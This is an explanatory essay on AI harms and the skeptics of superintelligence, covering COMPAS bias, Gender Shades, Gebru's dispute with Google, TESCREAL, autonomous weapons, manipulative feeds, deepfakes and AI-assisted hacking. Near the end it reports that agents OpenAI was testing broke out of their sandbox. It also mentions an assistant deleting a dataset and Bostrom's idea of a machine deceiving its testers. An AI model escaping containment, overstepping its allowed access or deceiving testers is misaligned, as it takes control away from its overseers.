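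In May 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores with what the defendants did next. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept those from before trial, and matched names and birth dates to court and jail records. In a sample of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong. They counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, and they treated any score of 5 or more as a flag, a prediction that the person would reoffend. For the 7,214 people with enough records, the results for black and white defendants were:

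| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Non-reoffenders with a flag | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders without a flag | 28% | 48% |

The table supports both ProPublica's conclusion that COMPAS was biased against black people and Northpointe's answer that the scores were fair. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 805 of 1,795 who were black and 349 of 1,488 who were white. Northpointe argued that a flag meant nearly the same thing for both groups, since about six in ten flagged defendants in each reoffended.

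The reporters also used regression, a statistical method for comparing people who are alike in other respects, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to be flagged than white defendants of the same age, sex, criminal record and later conduct. This finding is less secure because it depends on how the statistical model handles age, and because outsiders could not check Northpointe's exact calculations, which the company told ProPublica were proprietary.

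### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that no imperfect score can satisfy both ProPublica and Northpointe when one group reoffends more often than the other. Her proof uses one equation:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged. The base rate, p, is the share of the whole group who reoffend. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of reoffenders who are flagged.

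Suppose a score has a PPV and TPR of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 defendants. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the score flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of everyone flagged, so the score must also flag 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The score flags 180 of them and 120 of the 700 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 17%. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but someone who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

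In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If flagged white defendants had reoffended at the same rate as flagged black defendants, and the flags had caught the same share of reoffenders in both groups, the white false positive rate would still have been about 27%, against 45% for black defendants. The difference in reoffending rates therefore explains most, but not all, of the gap in false positive rates.

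Better programming cannot remove the conflict unless it makes prediction perfect. A county could raise the cut-off for black defendants until the false positive rates matched, but a flag would then mean a higher risk for a black defendant than for a white one. Somebody has to choose between equal error rates and flags that mean the same for both groups, and Chouldechova points out that fairness is an ethical concept, not a statistical one. The effect of that choice depends on what a flag leads to. If a flag added twelve months to a sentence, her method implies that, among defendants who would never reoffend, black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants. If a flag instead led to a place in a treatment programme, the group flagged less often would be at a disadvantage.

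Both tests also rely on arrest records, which are an imperfect measure of crime. Suppose 40% of the defendants from each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime, but police arrest three quarters of the offenders in one and half in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 30% and 20%. A program that learns from them will rate people from the first neighbourhood as more dangerous, and it can still pass Northpointe's test, because the test uses the same records.

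Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a separate mistake in the reporters' work. They had applied their two-year cut-off to non-reoffenders but not to reoffenders, and so kept too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. Correcting the mistake barely changes the false positive rates, which are calculated only from non-reoffenders. But the mistake made flags look more reliable than they were, which helped Northpointe's side of the argument.

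### Judgements that nobody corrects

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked for a hedge fund, gave a general account of such systems in her 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. The title refers to models that do damage, operate on a large scale and are opaque to the people they are used to judge. She did not object to prediction itself. Baseball statisticians, she observed, compare their forecasts with results all season and correct them. But an employer whose software rejects a good applicant never finds out how well that person would have worked, so nothing prompts the employer to fix the software.

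Acting on some models' predictions creates evidence that appears to support them. If a program sends more officers to a poor neighbourhood because of past arrests there, the officers will see more minor offences, and the new arrests will seem to show that the program was right.

One of O'Neil's cases is Sarah Wysocki, a teacher in Washington, DC, with good reviews from her principal and from parents. The school district dismissed her in 2011 after she scored poorly on a formula based on her pupils' test results. Wysocki suspected that somebody had inflated the pupils' scores the year before, which would have made it look as if she had set them back, but she could not prove it. The formula was ordinary statistics, and O'Neil's argument does not involve superintelligence or even very advanced AI. The formula was dangerous because the school district had the authority to dismiss people based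 on its results.

### Faces that software misread

Tests that use photographs of known people avoid the problem with arrest records, because the correct answer doesn't depend on the police. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. They had found that lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one collection of photographs researchers used for such tests and 86% of another, so a program could do well on either while failing on darker faces.

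They therefore gathered official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale that Buolamwini and Gebru then divided into "lighter" and "darker". The error rates were:

| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
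|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as 1 − PPV. But for Microsoft and IBM, the figures for the four groups are consistent with the overall rate only if each is the share of that group's faces the program got wrong, which is how most readers understand them.

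Many of the African photographs were less sharp than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. So Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the photographs were good and the parliament had both lighter and darker members. Microsoft's program made no mistakes there on men or lighter women, but misclassified 23.8% of the darker women.

The study is often misreported. The Swaddle, for example, described it as showing how often facial recognition software misidentifies dark-skinned women. The three programs tested guessed a person's sex, and none of them did facial recognition, which means matching a face to a particular person. A wrong guess about someone's sex will rarely lead to jail. Buolamwini and Gebru relied on earlier research when they discussed the danger of wrongful arrest. That research had found that recognition systems of the kind American police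 use were less accurate for black people, women and young adults.

When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test in 2018, all three companies had cut their error rates for darker women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Unlike the conflict over COMPAS, companies could reduce this bias without disadvantaging anyone else. But a more accurate program also makes it easier to watch the people it once misclassified, and many of the critics now asked who owned such systems and whether anyone could refuse them.

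### Stochastic parrots and the break with Google

By 2020 Gebru was co-leading Google's ethical AI team. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), she, the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues asked whether language models had become too big. These models learn to predict text by training on enormous quantities of it. The largest in their survey had more than 4,000 times as many adjustable numbers as a leading model of 2019.

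Their first objection was that the environmental harm and the benefits go to different people. They asked whether it was fair for residents of the Maldives, which rising seas may cover by 2100, to bear the environmental harm of English models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. Their most striking figure was an estimate that one training project had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Google engineers under David Patterson later calculated that this estimate was 88 times too high. The question about fairness remains, but that project is a poor example of the environmental harm.

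Bender and colleagues also argued that a huge collection of text is not necessarily diverse. Young people and people in rich countries write more of the internet than others do. Some collections drew on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Engineers also removed pages that contained words from a list of obscenities, some of which gay and transgender people use about themselves. Each step reduced the share of text from already marginalized people.

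"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its description of a language model as a system that strings words together by probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Bender and her three co-authors feared that readers would find meaning in fluent text anyway, and would trust it or suffer abuse from it. The four kept to these present dangers in 2023, when they answered an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Their description has proved a poor guide to what models would be able to do. They wrote that language models succeed only at tasks that a system can approach by manipulating the form of language, and many readers took this to mean that the models' abilities would stay limited. Models now write working software, which people can test by running it. The warnings about skewed text and misplaced trust do not depend on the models being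 weak, since people may trust a more capable model more than they should.

Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper before it appeared. By her account, which Data Center Dynamics reported, managers called her to a surprise meeting and gave no reason. She replied that she would not retract it without further discussion, and that if there was none she would resign after a suitable interval. On 2 December 2020 she announced that Google had forced her out. Google said she had resigned, and Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, said the paper ignored too much recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition in her support, according to MIT Technology Review (2020).

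On either account, Google had the power to decide whether its own researchers could criticise a technology central to its business. *Introduction for the special issue* (Burrell and Metcalf, 2024) makes the much broader claim that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what mainstream computer science journals and conferences can publish. Gebru's case only partly supports this claim, because her paper came out at a computer science conference three months later and the dispute brought it far more readers.

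### The workers behind the software

In 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Time reports that one of its main subjects is the AI industry's dependence on workers in poorly paid, insecure jobs, many of them in poorer countries. Gebru told the magazine that many people want to imagine that "the machine is sentient" and that no humans are involved. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo had reported that workers in Kenya earned between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for reading descriptions of murder, torture and child abuse, so that OpenAI could train a filter to detect such material. The work of building the system harmed these workers, and it would have harmed them just as much if the system had worked perfectly.

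In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, wrote about the people who use such systems at work. They consider "AI" a marketing term for unrelated products. They argue that a manager can use a program as a reason to cut pay or staff without believing that it can do anyone's job. The jobs that remain then get worse, because employees spend their time correcting what the program produces.

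A 2023 case resembles what Bender and Hanna describe. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, told its helpline staff that it would close the helpline soon after they had voted for a union. It denied that its chatbot was a replacement, and within weeks it had to take the chatbot offline for giving dieting advice to people with eating disorders. Bender and Hanna's argument is most convincing when the software does the work badly, as it did here. Employers have a stronger reason to replace people when the software does the work well, and the mass unemployment that Dubhashi and Lappin feared then becomes the larger worry.

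In Bender and Hanna's view, people who promise that superintelligence will bring paradise believe the same myth as people who predict it will cause extinction, since both expect an all-powerful machine.

### The ideas behind AGI

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres asked where that expectation came from. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements they consider closely related. Supporters of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism look forward to enhanced humans, superhuman machines or the settlement of space. Members of the rationalist community try to reason more clearly, and effective altruists try to do as much good as possible. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important things in ethics.

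Gebru and Torres published their paper in the journal First Monday in 2024, and DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces it as an answer to how AGI became a dominant goal. Early in the twentieth century, British and American eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and later thinkers hoped to do so through technology. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres trace the influence of these ideas on the people who founded, funded or inspired today's AGI companies. They argue that the eugenicists' prejudices survived, and that promises of safety and of benefit to all humanity help the companies avoid responsibility for present harm. One piece of evidence is a 1996 email to a transhumanist mailing list in which Bostrom used a racial slur and said that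 black people were less intelligent. In 2023 he apologised for the email and said he repudiated it.

In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) links the fear of extinction to the history of intelligence testing. The tests developed alongside eugenics and colonial rule, whose defenders held that more intelligent people were entitled to govern. Cave argues that people who equate intelligence with dominance will expect a more intelligent machine to dominate them.

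People who worry about extinction reply that an idea's origins do not show that it is false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also invented regression, and ProPublica used a descendant of his method to look for racial bias in COMPAS. Nobody thinks Galton's views count against ProPublica's results. None of the seven steps in the superintelligence argument requires a belief about race or about breeding better humans.

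The writer Ozy Brennan also objects to the label in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, but grants that it reveals assumptions outsiders easily miss. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both expect AI to shape humanity's future. Still, many people accept one of the seven views without the others, and some effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to enhance anybody. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Somebody who thinks AI may kill everyone within thirty years will work on AI, while somebody who doubts it may put climate change first, and neither needs an unusual philosophy.

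Brennan's answer is effective against any attempt to refute the extinction argument by pointing to its origins. It is less effective against Gebru and Torres's main claim, which is about why companies are racing to build AGI and whose interests they consider. History is relevant evidence for that claim. It can also matter when people cite the number of worried experts. If donors with one outlook paid for much of the research, as several critics maintain, the experts' agreement is weaker evidence than if they had all reached it independently.

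Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on history. According to an abstract on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society, they hold that engineers can test a system with a specific purpose for safety, but nobody can properly test an undefined one "like 'AGI'". A hospital can check a pneumonia program against a list of the cases it should handle, but no such list exists for a machine that is supposed to do anything, anywhere. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) explains that Gebru and Torres therefore conclude that engineers should build systems with a clear and limited purpose. Bostrom had also argued that good behaviour in tests would prove little about a superintelligence, but his reason was that the machine might be deceiving its testers.

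Between 2018 and 2024, Gebru shifted her attention from biased software to the beliefs of the people who finance AI, but she was concerned with justice from the start. Torres did change their mind. They were a longtermist philosopher before deciding that longtermism was dangerous, but they kept much of their fear of catastrophe. In a passage that Brennan quotes, Torres wrote that if technology keeps developing at its present rate, a global disaster is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if".

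### AGI as a sales argument

Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, then a Google employee, founded the AI Now Institute in New York in 2017 to study AI's effects on society. Whittaker argued in a 2021 essay, *The Steep Cost of Capture*, that recent progress in AI came less from new ideas than from data and computing power that a few companies already controlled. Their advantage grows because bigger models perform better, better models attract customers and investors, and the money pays for bigger models. University researchers who want to work on the largest systems have to ask those companies for access.

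In 2025 the AI Now Institute argued that the promise of AGI supports this arrangement, because a company that is always a few years from building a machine that can solve everything can justify almost any expense. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has argued that people are not organised to solve climate change, so the world should build more data centres and let AI solve it. AI Now objects that earlier salesmen at least had to explain how their product would fix a problem. The definition of AGI is also flexible. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

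AI Now is most persuasive about whose knowledge counts. If AGI is about to transform medicine or teaching, engineers become the experts on hospitals and schools, while nurses and teachers just have to live with the change. AI Now wants these workers to have a deciding voice on whether an employer brings in AI at all, a demand that makes sense however capable the software is.

AI Now's argument is weaker when it uses doubts about AGI as evidence. It cites an AAAI survey of nearly 500 researchers, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Those opinions date from early 2025, and models have advanced so far since then that the survey is now little evidence of their limits. AI Now recognises that the case about concentrated power gets stronger if AGI does arrive, because the same few companies would own it.

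AI Now also maintains that people who warn of extinction have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, by making AI seem all-powerful and feeding the idea of an arms race with China. OpenAI's founding announcement did combine great hopes with great fears. But a warning can speed up the thing it warns about and still be true. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. The letter helped start the American programme, which showed that such a bomb could be built.

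James O'Sullivan takes the critics' view further in his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He calls talk of superintelligence "a strategy for power", because it lets the people who build AI present themselves as the only ones who can keep it safe. He also credits superintelligence theorists with clarifying questions of control that later helped practical policy. His best evidence is the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for a lack of candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion but had no formal control over the board, offered to hire them all. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left. O'Sullivan concludes that companies put the language of safety aside when it conflicts with profit. Someone who fears extinction could agree with all of this and find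 it frightening, because the board that lost was meant to stop the company if its machines became dangerous.

The critics and the people who fear extinction disagree more deeply about what it would mean for a machine to do what humans want. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, finds it plausible that engineers may hand critical tasks to systems they cannot control, but he objects that plans to align AI with "human interests" assume that those interests do not conflict. Interests conflict even over a single risk score such as COMPAS. A defendant who will not reoffend wants a low false positive rate, a judge wants a flag to mean the same thing for everyone, and a possible victim wants the score to catch as many reoffenders as it can. Chouldechova's equation shows that they cannot all get what they want, even from a machine that does exactly what its makers intend.

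## People who use AI to deceive, attack and kill

A machine that does exactly what its user wants is dangerous if the user is a fraudster or a dictator. This threat exists even without biased programs or superintelligence, and several skeptics came to think it mattered more than either. Three of them had argued publicly against the superintelligence scenario: Oren Etzioni, who polled AAAI's fellows about it; Toby Walsh, who campaigned against autonomous weapons; and François Chollet, who worried about social media feeds.

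### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. When Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warned about AI in 2014, he replied that the frightening stories were wrong because they equated intelligence with autonomy. The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reprints a passage in which he wrote that expecting AI to act for its own purposes is like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations.

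In March 2016, AAAI sent 193 of its fellows a single question on his behalf. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the 80 answers, a response rate of 41%:

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

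Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that his poll had not asked about threats. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, though he was one of the best-known people warning of the danger. They wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that the poll's headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

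They also cited a survey that did ask about danger, for which Bostrom and a colleague contacted the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of the 29 who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. That is thin evidence too, because so few replied and a "bad" outcome may be far less severe than extinction.

Etzioni's response was friendly but did not answer the main objection. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, said that everyone agreed on the need for data, and said of the remaining differences that "time will tell". He never explained why a danger more than 25 years away deserved no attention. His poll is decent evidence of when respected researchers expected superintelligence in 2016, but it did not measure whether they feared it.

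A year later, in the lecture *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* at the Stevens Institute of Technology, Etzioni (2017) described what did worry him. He treated intelligence and autonomy as separate scales. AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a champion at Go, was intelligent in a narrow way but could not decide to play another game. A computer virus has no intelligence but does great damage because it spreads by itself. He argued that a more intelligent weapon might therefore spare civilians, but that a weapon that chose whom to kill without a person's approval was "the stuff of nightmares". He still opposed a pause in AI research, because he feared such weapons more in the hands of terrorists and rogue states than in those of the American military. He wanted every AI system to have an off switch, owners to be legally responsible for what their systems do, and bots to be required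 to disclose that they are not people.

The distinction is sound, but a company can still endanger people by building both qualities into one product. AI companies now sell agents, programs that work towards a goal for hours with little supervision, because customers want them. Etzioni knew that obedient software could do harm. He told his audience about an assistant that is asked to free space on a hard drive and deletes a dataset that took years to assemble. His 1994 paper with Daniel Weld, *The First Law of Robotics*, discussed how to prevent such accidents.

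### Walsh and the cheap weapon

Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he argued that thinking faster does not necessarily mean thinking better. Vinge himself had wondered whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Walsh also expected diminishing returns. If a machine's first redesign of itself adds 10 points to some measure of ability, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never passes 20 points. If each gain were a tenth larger than the last, the total would have no ceiling, and Walsh did not show which pattern to expect. He still expected machines to become capable. His 2018 book *2062* takes its title from the year by which experts he had surveyed expected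 machines to match people.

In July 2015, Walsh had helped to organise an open letter against autonomous weapons, which thousands of AI researchers signed. It defined them as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, which excluded drones whose pilots make all targeting decisions. The signatories argued that factories could produce autonomous weapons cheaply because, unlike nuclear bombs, they need no rare or expensive materials. They warned that if one major power built such weapons, others would follow, and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and soon reach the black market.

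This argument doesn't require a machine that improves itself or wants anything. Walsh has also pointed out that tyrants have always needed soldiers willing to carry out a massacre, whereas a programmer could direct thousands of machines that never refuse. Better technology makes this problem worse, unlike the dangers of brittle software, though a brittle weapon would also kill the wrong people.

The usual reply, which Etzioni makes, is that rivals will build the weapons anyway. Walsh cites the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons to argue that a ban doesn't have to stop every violator if it makes arms companies and most armies unwilling to deal in the weapon. He had some success with a smaller target in 2018, when more than 50 researchers joined his boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a laboratory with an arms manufacturer. Universities, unlike armies, depend on the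 goodwill of foreign academics, and within days KAIST's president promised not to develop weapons that lacked meaningful human control. Walsh then called off the boycott.

### Chollet and the feed

Chollet was an engineer at Google, known for Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017), he argued that intelligence depends on a person's surroundings as well as their brain, so it can't simply be turned up. A child who grows up without language or culture can do very little, and most of what adults can do depends on tools, books and other people. A cleverer brain therefore could not design a still cleverer one by itself. He noted that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and more researchers, but he thought its progress was roughly steady because each discovery is harder than the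 last. His point about culture applies less to a machine that can read most of what people have written and run in a million copies.

Four months later he published *What Worries Me About AI*. The press had just reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users for political campaigns. Chollet's fear was of a loop that works like this:

1. A platform records what a person reads, writes and likes, and estimates that person's opinions.
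2. Whoever controls the platform chooses a target, such as more time on the site or more support for a government.
3. A program selects the posts the person will see.
4. The platform measures how the person's behaviour has changed.
5. The program shows more of whatever moved the person towards the target and less of everything else, then selects the next posts.

This is how a program learns a video game by trial and reward, but here it learns to influence a person. Without needing to understand why, it can discover that people warm to an opinion when they see friends approve of it, or drop one when their own posts about it attract only hostile replies. Chollet thought the danger lay in one organisation controlling both the measurement and the feed, and he wanted users to choose what the feed should optimise for.

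Small effects could add up. If a feed persuaded 1% of a policy's remaining opponents each week, about 41% of the original opponents would have changed their minds after a year. This assumes that nobody changes back and that friends, newspapers and rival platforms never influence people in the opposite direction.

Experiments give his theory partial support. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Over three months, those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. This did not test Chollet's loop directly, because the ranked feeds had been designed to hold attention, not to change opinions. A 2025 study by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues came closer. For ten days they raised or lowered the number of bitterly partisan posts that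 about 1,250 people saw on X, which shifted people's feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. So a feed can move people a little in a chosen direction, but nobody knows whether the effect would build up over years, as Chollet feared.

Chollet expressed doubt about superintelligence and worry about misuse within months of each other, and Walsh expressed both within a year. Neither had to give up any of his doubt to worry about misuse.

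### A joint forecast and a withheld program

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018 by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, had authors on both sides of the superintelligence dispute. The 26 included Dafoe and Roman Yampolskiy, who take the risk of extinction seriously, and Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had long argued that robots are tools and that their owners should be responsible for them. They could work together partly because the paper covered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years.

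Brundage, Avin and colleagues mainly argued that AI would make familiar attacks cheaper by reducing the labour they require. A fraudster can send the same clumsy email to a million people, or study one victim and write something convincing, but has no time to write a million convincing emails. If a fraudster can prepare 16 tailored messages a day and one in 20 succeeds, they deceive less than one person a day on average. With software that prepares 10,000 a day and has half the success rate, they would deceive 250. Brundage, Avin and colleagues also expected AI to make new attacks possible, such as attacks on the weaknesses of other AI systems. They suggested that researchers consider, before publishing a discovery, how criminals might use it.

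OpenAI tried this a year later with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a headline with several plausible paragraphs. In February 2019 it released only a small version and said it was holding back the full one for fear of misuse. Many researchers accused the company of seeking publicity and of preventing others from checking its work. Etzioni took the danger seriously. He called GPT-2 a "watershed moment" for forgery and expected "rogue actors" to use the stronger tools that would follow, in an article excerpted in HSToday's *How Will We Prevent AI-Based Forgery?*

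A team from the University of Washington and Etzioni's institute came to the opposite conclusion about publication. It built Grover, a similar program that wrote fake news, and planned to release it because Grover was also good at recognising its own work, with an accuracy of 92%, according to Futurism. *Fake News Detector*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put the accuracy of detectors built on other models at 78% and warned that larger models could fool the detectors. That warning was right, and in 2023 OpenAI withdrew a detector of its own that had caught only about a quarter of AI-written text.

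In August 2019 two recent graduates said they had rebuilt the full version of the withheld program with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, told Research Live (2020) that he knew of no real use of machine-written disinformation either. He explained that the programs were hard to steer and that a propagandist has no use for random false stories. Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* described imitation of fringe websites as the most likely abuse, but noted that most readers do not change their minds after seeing misinformation. OpenAI's critics were right about GPT-2 itself, but the delay did little harm, and nobody could have been sure in February how people would use the program.

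### The flood that did not come

By the middle of 2023 Etzioni feared that deepfakes (realistic forgeries of images, video or voices) would swing a major election. In January 2024 he founded TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that offered free tools for detecting deepfakes. GeekWire's *New AI nonprofit TrueMedia, led by Oren Etzioni* reported that the group predicted "a tsunami of disinformation" in that year's elections because forgery had become cheap.

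About 15 people built TrueMedia.org's deepfake detector, which analysed more than 60,000 images, videos and audio clips. The service closed in January 2025. "There wasn't the tsunami of disinformation that we were worried about," Etzioni said in GeekWire's *TrueMedia.org plans to shutter and open-source its AI deepfake detector*. He acknowledged that he had been wrong about 2024, but warned that society was still unprepared for a large, coordinated attack. Researchers at Georgetown University later took over the technology.

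Other evidence supports his admission. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections and found that half were not meant to deceive. In Venezuela, for instance, journalists used AI-generated presenters to avoid arrest. Most of the deceptive cases would have been cheap to produce without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the political misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. The most worrying case was a fake recording that spread in Slovakia in September 2023, two days before an election. In it, a party leader seemed to discuss how to rig the vote. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording was the reason.

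Etzioni correctly predicted that forgery would become cheap, but he wrongly assumed that its cost had been holding propagandists back. Putting a false caption on a real video costs nothing, and a propagandist still has to find people who will watch it and believe it. The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) makes the related point that AI helps everyone in politics do what they already did. It lets foreign agents write in a language they don't speak and helps candidates with little money produce advertisements.

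Deepfakes did more damage where the forger had to deceive only one person. In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the firm's finance chief, were deepfakes.

Etzioni was already warning about terrorists with AI weapons and bots that pose as people in 2017, and he turned to disinformation in 2019. The New York Times' *An A.I. Researcher Takes On Election Deepfakes* exaggerates how much his views changed when it says he "was once an optimist". His clearest change of belief came in 2025, when he concluded that he had overestimated the threat to the 2024 elections.

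### Hackers and drones

The forecasts about computer attacks have held up better. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the work, and had broken into a few of them. A year later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose at least eightfold, though AI probably does not account for all of the increase.

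The British agency said these attacks were faster and cheaper than earlier ones but not a new type of attack, and that ordinary good security would stop nearly all of them. Brundage, Avin and colleagues had therefore described the main effect correctly but expected it too soon. The five years their forecast covered ended in early 2023, before most of this happened.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. Nobody had told them to, so the incident does not fit the category of misuse. Etzioni debated the case with Max Tegmark, a physicist who fears extinction. Tegmark saw it as a case of rogue AI, while Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, blamed human error. But they agreed that companies cannot regulate themselves and that AI systems should have only the access they need. In an earlier conversation on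 the Seattle radio station KUOW, they had also agreed that AI weapons could be devastating, especially in the hands of dictators.

*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes growing use of autonomous weapons, mainly drones, in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and elsewhere. Such reports often include drones that a person steers, which Walsh's letter did not cover. Even so, armies are moving in the direction he predicted, because jamming can cut a pilot's radio link, which gives them a reason to let the drone finish its attack alone. The letter's worst case, in which machines hunt down an ethnic group, has not happened.

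Diplomacy has been much slower. In November 2026 governments met in Geneva to review the UN convention that contains the ban on blinding lasers. By the middle of the conference 98 states supported a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block the rest. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), and the 128 countries agreed to keep talking until 2028. They committed to developing rules by then, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that American and Russian opposition left open whether the rules would be binding. So far, Walsh's fear of an arms race has proved better founded than his hope that the laser ban would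 be a model.

### When misuse could threaten everyone

Most misuse cannot come close to causing extinction, because the damage is roughly proportional to the attacker's effort. A fraudster has to deceive each victim, and banks learn from the first few cases. The damage from an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war can grow without further effort from the attacker, because a contagious disease spreads on its own and a nuclear power that believes it is under attack may fire weapons the attacker never controlled.

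The worry about pandemics is that AI will give many more people the rare skills needed to cause one. Suppose one person in 10 million would release a deadly germ if they could. If 30,000 people have the skills, the expected number of attackers is 0.003. If AI gives the skills to 30 million, the expected number is three. This calculation overstates the change, since an attacker also needs materials and practical experience that a computer can't supply.

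Tests of how much AI models help with biological attacks have become more troubling as the models have improved. In January 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, found that teams with a language model planned such attacks no better than teams with only the internet. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened the safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would give real help with such attacks to people with basic technical training.

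Even a terrible pandemic would probably leave survivors. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 from nuclear war, compared with one in ten from AI with the wrong goals. These are personal judgements rather than calculations, but they show that someone who ranks runaway AI first can also take misuse very seriously.

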